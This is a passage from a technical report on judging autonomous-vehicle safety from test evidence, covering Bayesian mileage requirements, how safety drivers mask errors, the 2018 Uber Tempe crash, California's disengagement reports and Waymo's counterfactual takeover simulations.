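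*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is stricter about the learned parts of the system. It says data from earlier versions probably can't be used to support a reliability claim about a new one, because nobody can explain the models' behaviour well enough to say what has stayed the same. For example, Ren and colleagues' retrained system improved overall but got worse at cut-ins.

However, discarding all the old miles seems excessive when an update changes little and the developer has tested it thoroughly. The 3/r rule has no way to give the old miles partial weight.

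### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor can give that credit by using Bayesian statistics, which combines the driving record with what the assessor believed beforehand. The assessor starts with a "prior", a set of probabilities for the possible crash rates, and revises it as miles accumulate. The result is a probability that the crash rate is below some limit. But a full prior assigns a probability to every possible rate, and nobody has good grounds for that much detail. When the record contains few or no crashes, these unsupported details can determine that final probability.

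Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, therefore ask the assessor for much less. In their main example, the assessor states only the probability θ that the death rate is already at or below an engineering goal ε before road testing, and a lower limit on the death rate that no real car could beat. Many priors fit these statements. The method, called conservative Bayesian inference, uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

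With no deaths on the record, the least favourable prior is simple. It puts all the optimistic belief, θ, exactly at the goal and all the doubt, 1 − θ, just above the limit p that the developer wants to demonstrate, where it is hardest to rule out. After n miles without a death, the probability that the rate is within the limit is then at least

θ exp(−εn) / [θ exp(−εn) + (1 − θ) exp(−pn)]

Setting this to 95 percent gives the distance needed:

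n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues took the human death rate as the limit and a rate 100 times lower as the goal. An assessor who is 90 percent sure beforehand that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's 275 million, while one who is only 10 percent sure needs 476 million. By the same formula, an assessor who is about 50 percent sure needs roughly RAND's figure, and one who is 95 percent sure needs no miles.

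The reduction in miles therefore comes from the prior belief, which has to be very strong. For the requirement to be as low as 69 million miles, the assessor must be 90 percent sure, before the car has driven on public roads, that it is 100 times safer than a human driver. If the assessor is 90 percent sure only that it is twice as safe, the requirement rises to 137 million miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest that simulation could support the prior belief, as could a backup system simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. They acknowledged in 2019 that justifying beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from autonomous vehicles was an unsolved problem. The method's advantage is that it makes the assessor state the belief openly, so others can challenge it.

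After one death, the Poisson calculation requires 1.15 billion miles to show a rate below 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles. The conservative method requires 3.88 billion, even for the assessor who began 90 percent sure, because the least favourable prior now puts the optimistic belief at the floor, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death in 10¹⁵ miles. A car that safe would almost never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence against the belief. With a floor of one death in 10¹² miles, the conservative requirement would fall to about 2.2 billion.

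To handle an update, the method adds one more belief, the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, all the old miles count and the new version needs none of its own. At 99 percent confidence, the new version needs about 19 million miles without a death. At 80 percent, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version drove.

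That last figure is counterintuitive, but it follows from the cautious assessor having to consider the possibility that the old version was nearly perfect and the new one is just over the limit. No number of old miles counts against that possibility, so only miles driven by the new version can rule it out. Beyond a certain point, further old miles even increase the requirement, because they make it more credible that the old version was exceptionally good without reducing the doubt about the update. Zhao and colleagues also point out that the assessor started with a 90 percent belief that the old version met the goal, but for the new version has only the comparison with its predecessor.

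A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would take about five weeks to cover 19 million miles and about ten months to cover 170 million. A developer that updates its software monthly could not finish even the shorter test before releasing the next version. Evidence that an update does no harm therefore has to come mainly from the tests the developer runs before releasing it.

The same approach applies when the software stays fixed and the surroundings change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car that has driven through the winter and will now drive in summer. They count scenarios (short episodes of traffic) instead of miles. Given 90 percent confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure were worth about 120 summer ones. More winter driving eventually added little,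 because it could not remove the doubt about whether summer is more dangerous. They leave cases where the software and the surroundings both change to future work.

A developer can also limit the harm if its beliefs turn out to be wrong. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes a proposal by Bishop and colleagues called "confidence bootstrapping", in which the developer starts with a small deployment and uses the safe miles it accumulates to justify a larger one. A fleet ten times as deadly as human drivers would have about a 10 percent chance of killing someone in its first million miles, but over 100 million miles it would kill about 11 people on average. Starting small does not make the early claim any more certain.

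### What scenario tests can add

Developers also stage difficult situations on test tracks and in simulators, where a pedestrian can step out a thousand times in a day. The hope is that these tests could replace some of the missing miles. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) examine when that is justified.

Their measure is the probability that the system fails in a scenario drawn at random from its normal operation. Multiplying the failure probability in each type of scenario by how often that type occurs, then adding up the results, gives this probability. Suppose another vehicle cuts in during 2 percent of scenarios, and the car fails in one in 1,000 of these and one in 100,000 of the rest. The overall probability is then about three in 100,000, and cut-ins account for two thirds of it.

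Targeted tests can greatly reduce the testing needed. By the 3/r rule, showing that the car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 cut-ins takes about 3,000 cut-ins without a failure. If cut-ins make up 2 percent of scenarios in ordinary driving, the car would have to go through about 150,000 scenarios to encounter that many. But without good data on how often each type of scenario occurs on real roads, neither a long list of passed tests nor a high score for covering many types can be converted into a crash rate.

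Scenario tests are not always better than ordinary driving at finding faults. Suppose a fault appears only in a situation that makes up one in 10,000 ordinary scenarios. If a test programme devotes 1 percent of its effort to that situation, it will occur 100 times as often in testing as in ordinary driving. But if the situation makes up 10 percent of ordinary driving, it will occur only a tenth as often in the same programme. The faults that ordinary driving reveals also tend to matter most in service. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60 percent of the faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many faults of that kind would hardly change a fleet's crash rate.

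Zhao and colleagues propose comparing failure rates to check whether a car fails as often in simulation as on the road. In their example, which uses invented numbers, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, or 3.4 percent, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, or 2.25 percent. The developer wants 95 percent confidence that the two rates are within two percentage points of each other, but the data support only 83 percent. Doubling the number of simulated tests raises this to 91 percent. The developer then improves the simulator, which now produces a rate of 2.9 percent and meets the 95 percent requirement. Running 50,000 simulated scenarios narrows the estimated near-miss rate to between 2.7 and 3.0 percent.

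That narrow range describes the simulator. The 500 road scenarios alone are consistent with anything from about 1.8 to 5 percent, and no amount of simulation narrows this wider range unless there are independent reasons to trust the simulator, such as well-tested physical models. The check also works best for frequent events like near misses. As Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, a small road sample will usually contain no very rare failures, so a simulator that wrongly produces none would still pass the check.

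## How a safety driver changes the crash record

The mileage formulas do not work for supervised miles because the safety driver prevents some crashes. Suppose the vehicle makes h errors per mile that would end in a crash if nobody stepped in, and the safety driver fails to correct a share m of them, by noticing too late or reacting badly. These errors then cause hm crashes per mile instead of h.

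The total also includes crashes that neither the system nor the human could have avoided, such as when another driver runs into the car at a red light, and crashes that happen because the human took over. If u is the rate of unavoidable crashes and t the rate of those that takeovers cause, then

supervised crash rate = hm + u + t

driverless crash rate = h + u

The comparison assumes the same software on the same roads.

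Crashes involving Uber's early test cars illustrate both extra terms. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists 37 crashes and other incidents in automated mode over 18 months, not counting the fatal crash described below. In 33 of them, another vehicle struck the test car, 25 times from behind. Most of these probably belong under u, although a car that brakes oddly can help cause a rear-end crash. In another incident, the test car hit a parked car when its operator steered away from an oncoming vehicle that had entered the lane. That crash belongs under t, even if the takeover prevented a worse one.

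Suppose the system makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles, the safety driver catches 99 percent of them, and u and t are small enough to ignore. The supervised fleet then has one crash per million miles. Without the safety driver, the same software crashes once every 10,000 miles, or 100 times as often. If these were all injury crashes, the supervised fleet would look about twice as safe as human drivers in Phoenix, whose injury crash rate Waymo estimates at 1.95 per million miles, while the driverless fleet would crash about 50 times as often as those drivers.

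### Why more supervised miles do not settle the question

If the system's errors follow a Poisson process and the human misses each one independently with probability m, the resulting crashes also follow a Poisson process, with rate hm. The probability of x crashes in n miles is

exp(−hmn) × (hmn)ˣ / x!

Here h and m appear only as a product, so every pair of values with the same product fits the crash record equally well. Driving more miles makes the estimate of the product more precise, but it cannot determine h and m separately.

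| Dangerous errors per million miles (h) | Share the human misses (m) | Supervised crashes per million miles | Driverless crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 percent | 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 percent | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 50 percent | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 100 percent | 1 | 1 |

Separating m from h takes information from outside the crash record. Experiments on human supervisors give some idea of m. Researchers try to estimate h by simulating what would have happened without each takeover, and the next section examines these simulations.

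If m is known, the 3/r rule can be adapted to supervised miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that h is below r, a fleet needs 3/(rm) supervised miles without a crash. For the benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, the requirement rises from 0.8 million driverless miles to 8 million supervised miles if the safety driver misses 10 percent of dangerous errors, and to 80 million if the driver misses 1 percent. If the driver never missed an error, no distance would be enough. To conclude anything about the system, the developer therefore has to show that its safety drivers miss at least a certain share of errors.

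The value of m also depends on the kind of error. A slow drift towards a parked car gives the human time to react, but a sudden swerve may not. Suppose the 100 dangerous errors per million miles consist of 90 slow ones, of which the human misses 0.1 percent, and 10 sudden ones, of which the human misses 9 percent. The supervised crash rate is still about one per million miles. Sudden errors cause 91 percent of those crashes but would account for only 10 percent of the danger without the human. A developer that fixed only the faults exposed by its supervised crashes would therefore leave most of the driverless risk in place.

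### What a bad record shows

A good supervised record therefore says little about driverless safety, but a bad one can count heavily against the system. Since the human cannot miss more than all of the errors, m is at most 1 and h is at least as large as hm. Putting this into the two formulas gives

driverless crash rate ≥ supervised crash rate − t

Suppose a fleet with safety drivers has eight injury crashes per million miles, over enough miles to rule out bad luck, and investigators find that a safety driver taking control caused one of the eight. Without safety drivers, the same fleet would have at least seven injury crashes per million miles, however attentive the drivers had been.

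It does require t to be small, or at least known. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which people had to avoid an obstacle. Those who had just taken over from automatic steering deviated further to the side and came closer in time to a collision than those who had been driving manually. A nervous safety driver might also brake unnecessarily and get hit from behind. But a developer would be unlikely to keep trained staff in its cars if they caused more crashes than they prevented, so a high crash rate is hard to attribute to them. This matters for Tesla's robotaxis, which have crashed with monitors aboard.

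A better defence is that the record doesn't reflect the planned service. The developer may have fixed the errors since, or it may have tested on harder roads than it plans to serve. In either case, the assumption behind the inequality would be false, and the developer would need evidence for the new software or the easier roads.

### How often people miss the system's errors

The human in the example above catches 99 percent of dangerous errors, and experiments suggest that this is optimistic for ordinary drivers. Rice University (2019) reported a study in which 60 licensed drivers spent 40 minutes in a simulated automated car. They did not have to steer or brake, but they had to watch vehicles stopped at junctions and identify any that intruded dangerously into their lane. The automation could not detect these intrusions. Even in the first 10 minutes, the drivers' success rate was at best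 close to 88 percent, and their accuracy fell by 7 to 21 percent over the drive.

If m were 12 percent, the fleet in the example would have 12 crashes per million miles with the human aboard instead of one. But the 12 percent figure is only a rough guide to m, because it counts failures to spot a badly stopped vehicle rather than failures to prevent a crash. A supervisor may notice late and still brake in time, or notice at once and steer the wrong way.

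In an earlier 40-minute experiment, *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), detection also fell sharply and reactions slowed as the drive went on. The participants rated the job as demanding and stressful. *Underload on the Road*, a 2021 review, reports that performance on this kind of task declines mainly in the first 15 minutes and then levels off for the next 30 to 90 minutes. A decline is more likely when targets are rare and the task is undemanding, and both are true of monitoring a good automated car.

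Some of the decline would happen at the wheel of any car. In *Mind the road*, Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues (2025) had 28 people drive a simulator for an hour and monitor an automated one for another hour. Signs of fatigue in brain activity and eye closure increased over time in both, but were stronger overall during monitoring. The experiment did not measure how many failures the drivers missed. Scanlon and colleagues also describe a study in which Greenlee and colleagues gave the same 40-minute detection task to people driving manually and to people in an automated car. Both groups detected fewer hazards as time passed, but only the automated group became worse at telling hazards from harmless vehicles, and it also raised more false alarms. In a real test car, more false alarms could mean more needless takeovers, which would increase t as well as m.

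The psychologist Peter Hancock argues that the decline in vigilance is largely a product of the laboratory, where experimenters ask people to keep watch when they have no reason of their own to do so. However, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a 2025 review, reports that studies of automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring have consistently found the decline in realistic settings too. That is convincing evidence that vigilance declines, but Hancock's point still makes it unwise to assume that the decline measured in a simulator would be the same size on a city street, where supervisors have a reason to stay alert because they could kill someone.

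After noticing an error, the safety driver still has to react in time. At 45 miles per hour a car covers 66 feet every second, so even a short delay can cause a crash. The hardest errors to handle are "silent failures", in which the system gives no warning because it has not detected anything wrong. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) cites an experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues in which drivers braked later and took over less well after a silent failure than drivers did in manual driving.

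The car's controls can make this harder. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) had 24 drivers overtake slower traffic in a simulator while an automated system did part of the steering. In every automated run, the system silently steered towards a motorcyclist, and only the driver could prevent the collision. Drivers felt less in control when the system resisted their steering, and the more the driver and system steered against each other, the less drivers felt that the car understood them. These findings concern drivers' perceptions of a deliberately simple system and don't provide a value for m.

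None of these experiments tested professional safety drivers, whom companies select, train and pay to watch. In *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, Goodall (2021) thinks they perform differently from members of the public, who may be distracted, tired or new to the technology, so crash rates from their test drives probably would not apply to the public. Safety drivers in California made 159,840 unplanned takeovers in 3.67 million miles between 2014 and 2018, or one every 23 miles. The count excludes the times they should have intervened but did not, which m measures.

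### Why supervision may get worse as the system gets better

Automation also fails more often in the experiments than in road testing. In George and colleagues' experiment, it failed in every automated run, and each run was less than a mile long and took under two minutes. In *How Can I Trust You?*, 40 drivers each took three drives of about 15 minutes, and the automation failed in the third. A car that averages 25 miles per hour and makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles would make one every 400 hours, or about once every 100 shifts for a safety driver working four hours a day.

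People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. The NTSB cites research on this going back to 1982, along with evidence that the resulting complacency played a part in air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. A safety driver who has watched the car handle a junction correctly several hundred times has good reason to expect it to do so again, and on nearly every trip gains little by checking.

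Better software may not reduce crashes during testing if safety drivers miss a larger share of dangerous errors as those errors become rarer. Suppose an update cuts dangerous errors from 100 to 20 per million miles, and the safety driver, with less to do, goes from missing 1 percent of them to missing 10 percent. Supervised crashes double from one to two per million miles, although the system has become five times safer to run alone. A developer that watched only the supervised crash rate would wrongly conclude that the update had made the system less safe.

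Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the safety of a road test depends on the human and the system together, because human performance changes with the system's failure rate. A supervisor who sees the system fail every few minutes expects trouble and stays alert. If the system almost never fails, even an inattentive supervisor may be good enough. They expect the greatest danger in between, where failures are too common for the car to be safe alone but too rare to keep the supervisor alert.

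This argument implies that a company should tighten supervision as its system matures, until the car by itself is nearly as safe as a human driver. Koopman and Osyk illustrate the effect with hypothetical curves, which don't establish the actual failure rate at which the danger peaks. Frequent minor takeovers may keep safety drivers in practice for longer than the rarity of dangerous errors would suggest. At one takeover every 23 miles, a driver in city traffic would take over about once an hour.

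### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own driving system, and one operator sat in the driver's seat. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and video from a camera facing the operator.

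| Seconds before impact | The system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Still looking down |
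| 1.5 | Switches to "other", partly in the car's path, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Switches back to "bicycle", fully in the car's path, and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer left |

The car hit her at 39 miles per hour, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

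The system had detected the pedestrian in plenty of time but never identified that she was crossing. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although operators told investigators that they routinely met people doing so.

Uber deliberately relied on the human operator to prevent a crash in an emergency. To avoid violent braking for false alarms, the software waited one second before responding to an emergency it had recognised, without alerting the operator to the delay. If the braking it was allowed to use could no longer prevent the crash by then, it slowed the car gently instead of braking hard to reduce the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking in automated mode, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes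 had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She had put it at the bottom of the centre console, and she looked down towards there for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to react in time to prevent the crash.

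About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned the same operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She could evidently respond to an alarm while distracted. But the alarm before the crash sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help her, and Uber depended on her watching the road to notice any danger before then.

Uber could have found out that she was not doing so, because every car had a camera pointed at the operator. Its rules banned phones and required operators to keep their hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually did so only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 operators breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos. She had completed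 the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

Uber had also cut its crews from two people to one about five months earlier. Until then, a second employee in the passenger seat had recorded unusual events on a laptop. A new tablet made the recording simpler, so Uber gave that job to the person at the wheel, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB concluded that the change gave the remaining operator more to do and removed someone who could have spotted a hazard or reminded her of her duties. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor oversight and weak precautions against complacency as contributing factors.

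Uber's cars had travelled this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times before the crash, or about 560,000 miles if they completed it each time. Even after that repetition, the system could not reliably predict the path of a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, a common hazard in a city, so the car still needed an attentive human to handle it.

### Crews, cameras and training

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it went back to having two people in each car. The person at the wheel only watched and drove, while the person in the passenger seat recorded events and also kept watch. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' self-driving affiliate Cruise, also used two people.

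If two people each miss 10 percent of dangerous errors, independently of each other, both will miss only 1 percent. Real crews will do worse because they sit through the same uneventful hours, each may count on the other to be watching, and a passenger who shouts a warning still has to wait for the driver to act. The second person may do more good by discouraging distractions, such as watching television, than by catching errors the driver misses.

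Uber also fitted a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor, who checks the video. It would very probably have caught the 26.5-second glance in Tempe. It helps less when a driver is watching the road but thinking about something else. In a simulator study, Scanlon and colleagues found that brain signals showed declining vigilance sooner than driving behaviour did, using sensors worn around the ear as well as a standard laboratory cap. The study did not produce a working alarm for test fleets.

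To reduce fatigue, Uber cut the maximum time each person could spend at the wheel per shift from ten hours to four, with a break after two. Shorter shifts should make drivers less drowsy, but they can do little about a loss of vigilance that mostly sets in during the first 15 minutes.

Training can at least teach drivers what to expect. Before the crash, Uber's three-week course included practice with motorised dummies that stepped into the road, so lack of training does not explain what happened. The new course added material on fatigue management, distraction and communication between the two crew members. AVSC, an industry consortium, recommends that the test driver's only responsibility be the safe operation of the car, and that companies provide monitoring and refresher training. It also recommends that companies inform drivers of known changes and limitations in the software. This matters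 after an update because a driver who has learned where the old version made mistakes may be watching for the wrong ones.

Uber also kept Volvo's automatic braking on during automated driving, which adds protection that does not depend on anyone's attention. All these measures make testing safer by reducing the share of errors that end in a crash. That also makes a crash-free supervised mile weaker evidence of how the driving system would perform without them.

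The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for dealing with inattentive operators before it lets them test. Koopman and Osyk would set a stricter requirement, that a developer show its supervisors are alert enough to respond in time, their response will be adequate, and the system fails in ways a human can manage. The third condition could rule out a car that seldom fails but swerves with half a second's warning, and allow one that fails more often but drifts slowly enough for a person to correct it.

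## Takeovers as evidence: counts and simulations

When a safety driver takes over and prevents a crash, the car's log records the takeover even though there is no crash to report. Takeovers can therefore reveal dangerous errors that may not appear in a good supervised crash record. California's regulators counted takeovers for more than a decade. Waymo has also simulated what its cars would have done if the human had not taken over.

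### What California counted

From 2014, companies testing automated vehicles on California's public roads had to report their automated miles and disengagements to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) every year. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the law defined a disengagement as switching off the automated mode because the technology had failed, or because safe operation required the test driver to take control at once. In a car with nobody at the wheel, it meant switching the system off for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public. The reports did not cover private roads, other states, simulations, systems below Level 3, or cars operating under a deployment permit, which a company needs for commercial service.

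Every year, journalists ranked the companies by miles driven per disengagement. Claims Journal (2020) called the disengagement reports a selective snapshot but the only standardized measure available to the American public. In 2019 Waymo had one disengagement every 13,219 miles over 1.45 million miles, according to VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports*. Automotive World's *Beyond disengagements and miles* put Cruise at about one every 12,200 miles over 831,040 miles. Zoox had about one every 1,700 miles, and Apple had one every 118.

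Even if disengagement rates are a fair way to rank the companies, Waymo's lead over Cruise meant little. The two rates correspond to about 110 and 68 disengagements, and with counts that low, such a small difference in rates could easily arise by chance.

The companies publicized their disengagement figures when they were favorable. In February 2019, Waymo (2019) announced that its rate had halved to one disengagement every 11,017 miles. When the reports for 2020 appeared, Cruise advertised one "reportable" disengagement per 28,520 miles. But The Robot Report, which quoted that figure, noted that most companies, including Waymo and Cruise, considered the reports misleading.

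### Why the ranking was misleading

Companies did not all count the same takeovers as disengagements. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called disengagements a "messy statistic" for this reason, and Chen and Shladover concluded that the definition was too imprecise to produce uniform reports. California's legal definition counted a takeover only if the technology failed or safety required it, but the state DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* said companies had to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. A company that followed the narrower reading would have looked much better than one that followed the broader reading, even if their cars drove identically.

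Driving on easier roads also raises the number of miles per takeover. Suppose a car needs one takeover every 1,000 miles in a city centre and one every 20,000 miles in quiet suburbs. If it drives half its miles in each place, it averages one takeover every 1,900 miles. If its developer cuts the city share to 10 percent, the average rises to one every 6,900 miles with no change to the software.

Between 2015 and 2019, Waymo had 15 crashes per million automated test miles and Cruise had 67, according to *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021). Waymo tested mainly in Santa Clara County and Cruise mainly in San Francisco, whose busier streets may explain much of the difference. In 92 percent of the crashes studied, another road user ran into the test car. But the 2019 disengagement rates did not reflect the more than fourfold difference in crash rates.

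The count also depends on the person at the wheel. In the notation of the previous section, where the system makes h dangerous errors per mile and the safety driver misses a share m of them,

takeover rate = (1 − m)h + p

where p is the rate of takeovers that were not needed to prevent a crash. Better software lowers the takeover rate by reducing h. But the rate also falls if safety drivers miss more errors, which raises m, or become less cautious, which lowers p. An operator who watches television for the whole trip, as Uber's did in Tempe, may hardly ever take over and so produce an excellent figure. A company that wants to climb the ranking can tell its safety drivers to wait a little longer before stepping in, which makes its testing more dangerous.

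Sometimes the system itself hands control to the safety driver. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, wanted to know whether Waymo's system could have handled such cases alone, for example by pulling over. Disengagement counts don't distinguish cases where a driverless car would have stopped harmlessly from cases where it would have needed a human to take over, with none in the car.

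Disengagement reports were more useful for identifying weak points. A study described in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) attributed 24 percent of the known disengagements to errors in predicting other road users' behavior, 21 percent to planning and 17 percent to perception. The companies' descriptions were too limited to establish root causes, and the shares depend on who classifies the disengagements. An earlier study by Boggs and colleagues, cited by Song and colleagues, attributed 35 percent to planning.

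### The last annual reports

The last annual reports before California dropped the requirement cover December 2024 to November 2025. The California DMV warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog nevertheless used them to criticize Nuro, which was preparing a robotaxi service with Uber, because its average had fallen from 2,044 miles per disengagement to 646 in a year. Worse software, harder roads or more cautious safety drivers could each explain the fall.

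By then, total test mileage was a poor basis for calculating miles per disengagement, because nearly half of it, 4.192 million miles, was driverless. The year before, the driverless share was 12 percent, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). If safety drivers had taken over once every 1,000 supervised miles in both years and the driverless cars had reported no disengagements, the larger driverless share alone would have raised total test miles per disengagement from 1,140 to about 1,900.

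### What replaced the disengagement count

California dropped disengagement reporting in the rules it adopted in April 2026. The California DMV explained in its statement of reasons that the reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies had lobbied for a narrower measure that would spare them from reporting routine takeovers. The state now asks them to report three kinds of event, along with crashes and mileage.

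| Event | What a company must report | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system "from reliably performing its portion of the dynamic driving task" | Supervised miles |
| Vehicle immobilization | "a stop on a public road in an active travel lane" after which the car cannot continue, so that staff must retrieve it or a person must drive it, on the spot or remotely | Driverless miles |
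| Braking event | Braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second that cuts speed by 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour) or more, on a road with a limit of 35 miles per hour or higher | Supervised and driverless test miles |

The reporting duty begins 120 days after the rules take effect, according to the January 2026 version of the California DMV's *Express Terms*.

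Immobilizations and braking events are harder to manipulate, because they do not depend on a safety driver's caution. Hard braking is still an ambiguous sign, because the count includes a car that rightly stops sharply for a child but omits one that fails to brake. Companies must state what kind of object triggered the braking, with "no recognized object" as one option, which should help separate false alarms from emergencies. But the 35-mile-per-hour threshold excludes most streets in San Francisco, where, as Chen and Shladover note, the limit is usually 25 or lower.

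The definition of a system failure leaves companies more discretion. It covers malfunctions and degraded performance, but a car can also get into danger when every component works as designed. Song and colleagues examined 41 crashes that followed a disengagement. They classed 19 of the disengagements as precautions by the operator and 16 as responses to another road user's reckless behaviour, and found none that resulted from a perception, hardware or software problem. If companies classify takeovers the same way under the new rule, they will report almost none like these as system failures. The crashes would still appear in the crash reports, but similar takeovers that ended safely would no longer be reported.

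The rule requires companies to report every system failure "irrespective of the results of simulations", so they cannot omit one because their own simulations predicted a harmless outcome.

### How Waymo replays a takeover

Simulation can still address the main weakness of counting takeovers, which is that a takeover that prevented a crash counts the same as one that prevented nothing. For the 2020 paper on Waymo's 6.1 million supervised and 65,000 driverless miles around Phoenix, Schwall and colleagues simulated what would have happened after each takeover if the safety driver had not acted, a method called counterfactual simulation.

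The simulation begins just before the takeover, with the car's actual position, orientation, speed and acceleration. Waymo feeds the recorded sensor data to its driving software and calculates where the car would have gone over the next few seconds. It uses the software version that was in the car that day. A newer version would probably have done better, but the result would have been misleading because Waymo had improved the software by studying these same takeovers.

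Waymo then checks whether the simulated car would ever have been in the same place at the same time as another road user, whose path is replayed as recorded. An overlap does not prove that they would have collided, because road users in a simple replay like this one cannot react to the simulated car.

When paths overlap in a simulation, Waymo replaces the other person's recorded path with a prediction of how that person would have responded. In its models, people react when something unexpected happens, such as the car ahead braking. They react after a delay, and there are limits on how hard they can brake or swerve. Waymo fitted the models to data from real collisions and near-collisions, with separate models for groups such as truck drivers, cyclists and pedestrians.

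If the two still touch, Waymo grades the contact by what the car hit and the speed and angle of impact. The scale comes from ISO 26262, an international safety standard for vehicle electronics. It runs from S0, where no injury is likely, to S3, where critical injuries are possible. S1 means at least a 10 percent chance of a minor injury or worse. Waymo also marks the S1 events that would set off an airbag in any vehicle involved.

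### What the simulations added to the record

Waymo's cars touched something 20 times on the road, and the simulations predicted another 27 contacts that safety drivers had avoided. In two of the 20 real contacts, the simulation predicted a moderately worse outcome without the takeover. Schwall and colleagues counted those two as simulated, which gives their published totals of 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts.

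The road record alone therefore shows 20 contacts instead of 47. Simulated contacts were a larger share of the more harmful events. They made up 13 of the 17 that reached S1 and five of the eight severe enough to set off an airbag. No contact, actual or simulated, reached S2 or S3.

The road record would also have given a false picture of the kinds of crash to expect.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
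|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, mostly at junctions | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Another vehicle reversing into the car | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist running into the stationary car | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

Judging by the actual contacts, the cars' main problem was other drivers hitting them from behind, which a safety driver can do little about while waiting at a red light. At junctions, where they had more time to act, the safety drivers prevented or softened 14 of the 15 angled collisions. Without them, angled collisions would have been almost as common as rear-end ones.

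Four of the simulated collisions happened in almost the same way. The car was slowing to turn right with its signal on, and another driver tried to pass it on the right. Each time the safety driver took over, but in the simulation the software went ahead with the turn. The road record contains no collision of this kind, so a developer relying on that record alone would have missed the pattern.

Schwall and colleagues emphasise that another road user broke a rule or drove badly in all eight airbag-level events. The five simulated ones involved a driver on the wrong side of the road, a tractor-trailer that ran a stop sign, two cars that pulled out from behind obstructions, and a driver who turned left across the Waymo car's path. The other driver may well have been at fault each time, but the safety drivers avoided all five collisions or made them less severe, so an attentive human could do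 something about them. Waymo points out that its operators are better placed to do this than ordinary drivers, because it selects people with good records and they have nothing to do but watch.

Only one of the 18 actual contacts happened in driverless mode. In September 2020, another driver rear-ended a Waymo car that was gradually slowing down, and the striking car's airbag went off. The other two actual airbag-level collisions happened with a safety driver aboard. In one, a driver going 57 mph in a 35 mph zone rear-ended the car, and in the other, a driver ran a red light.

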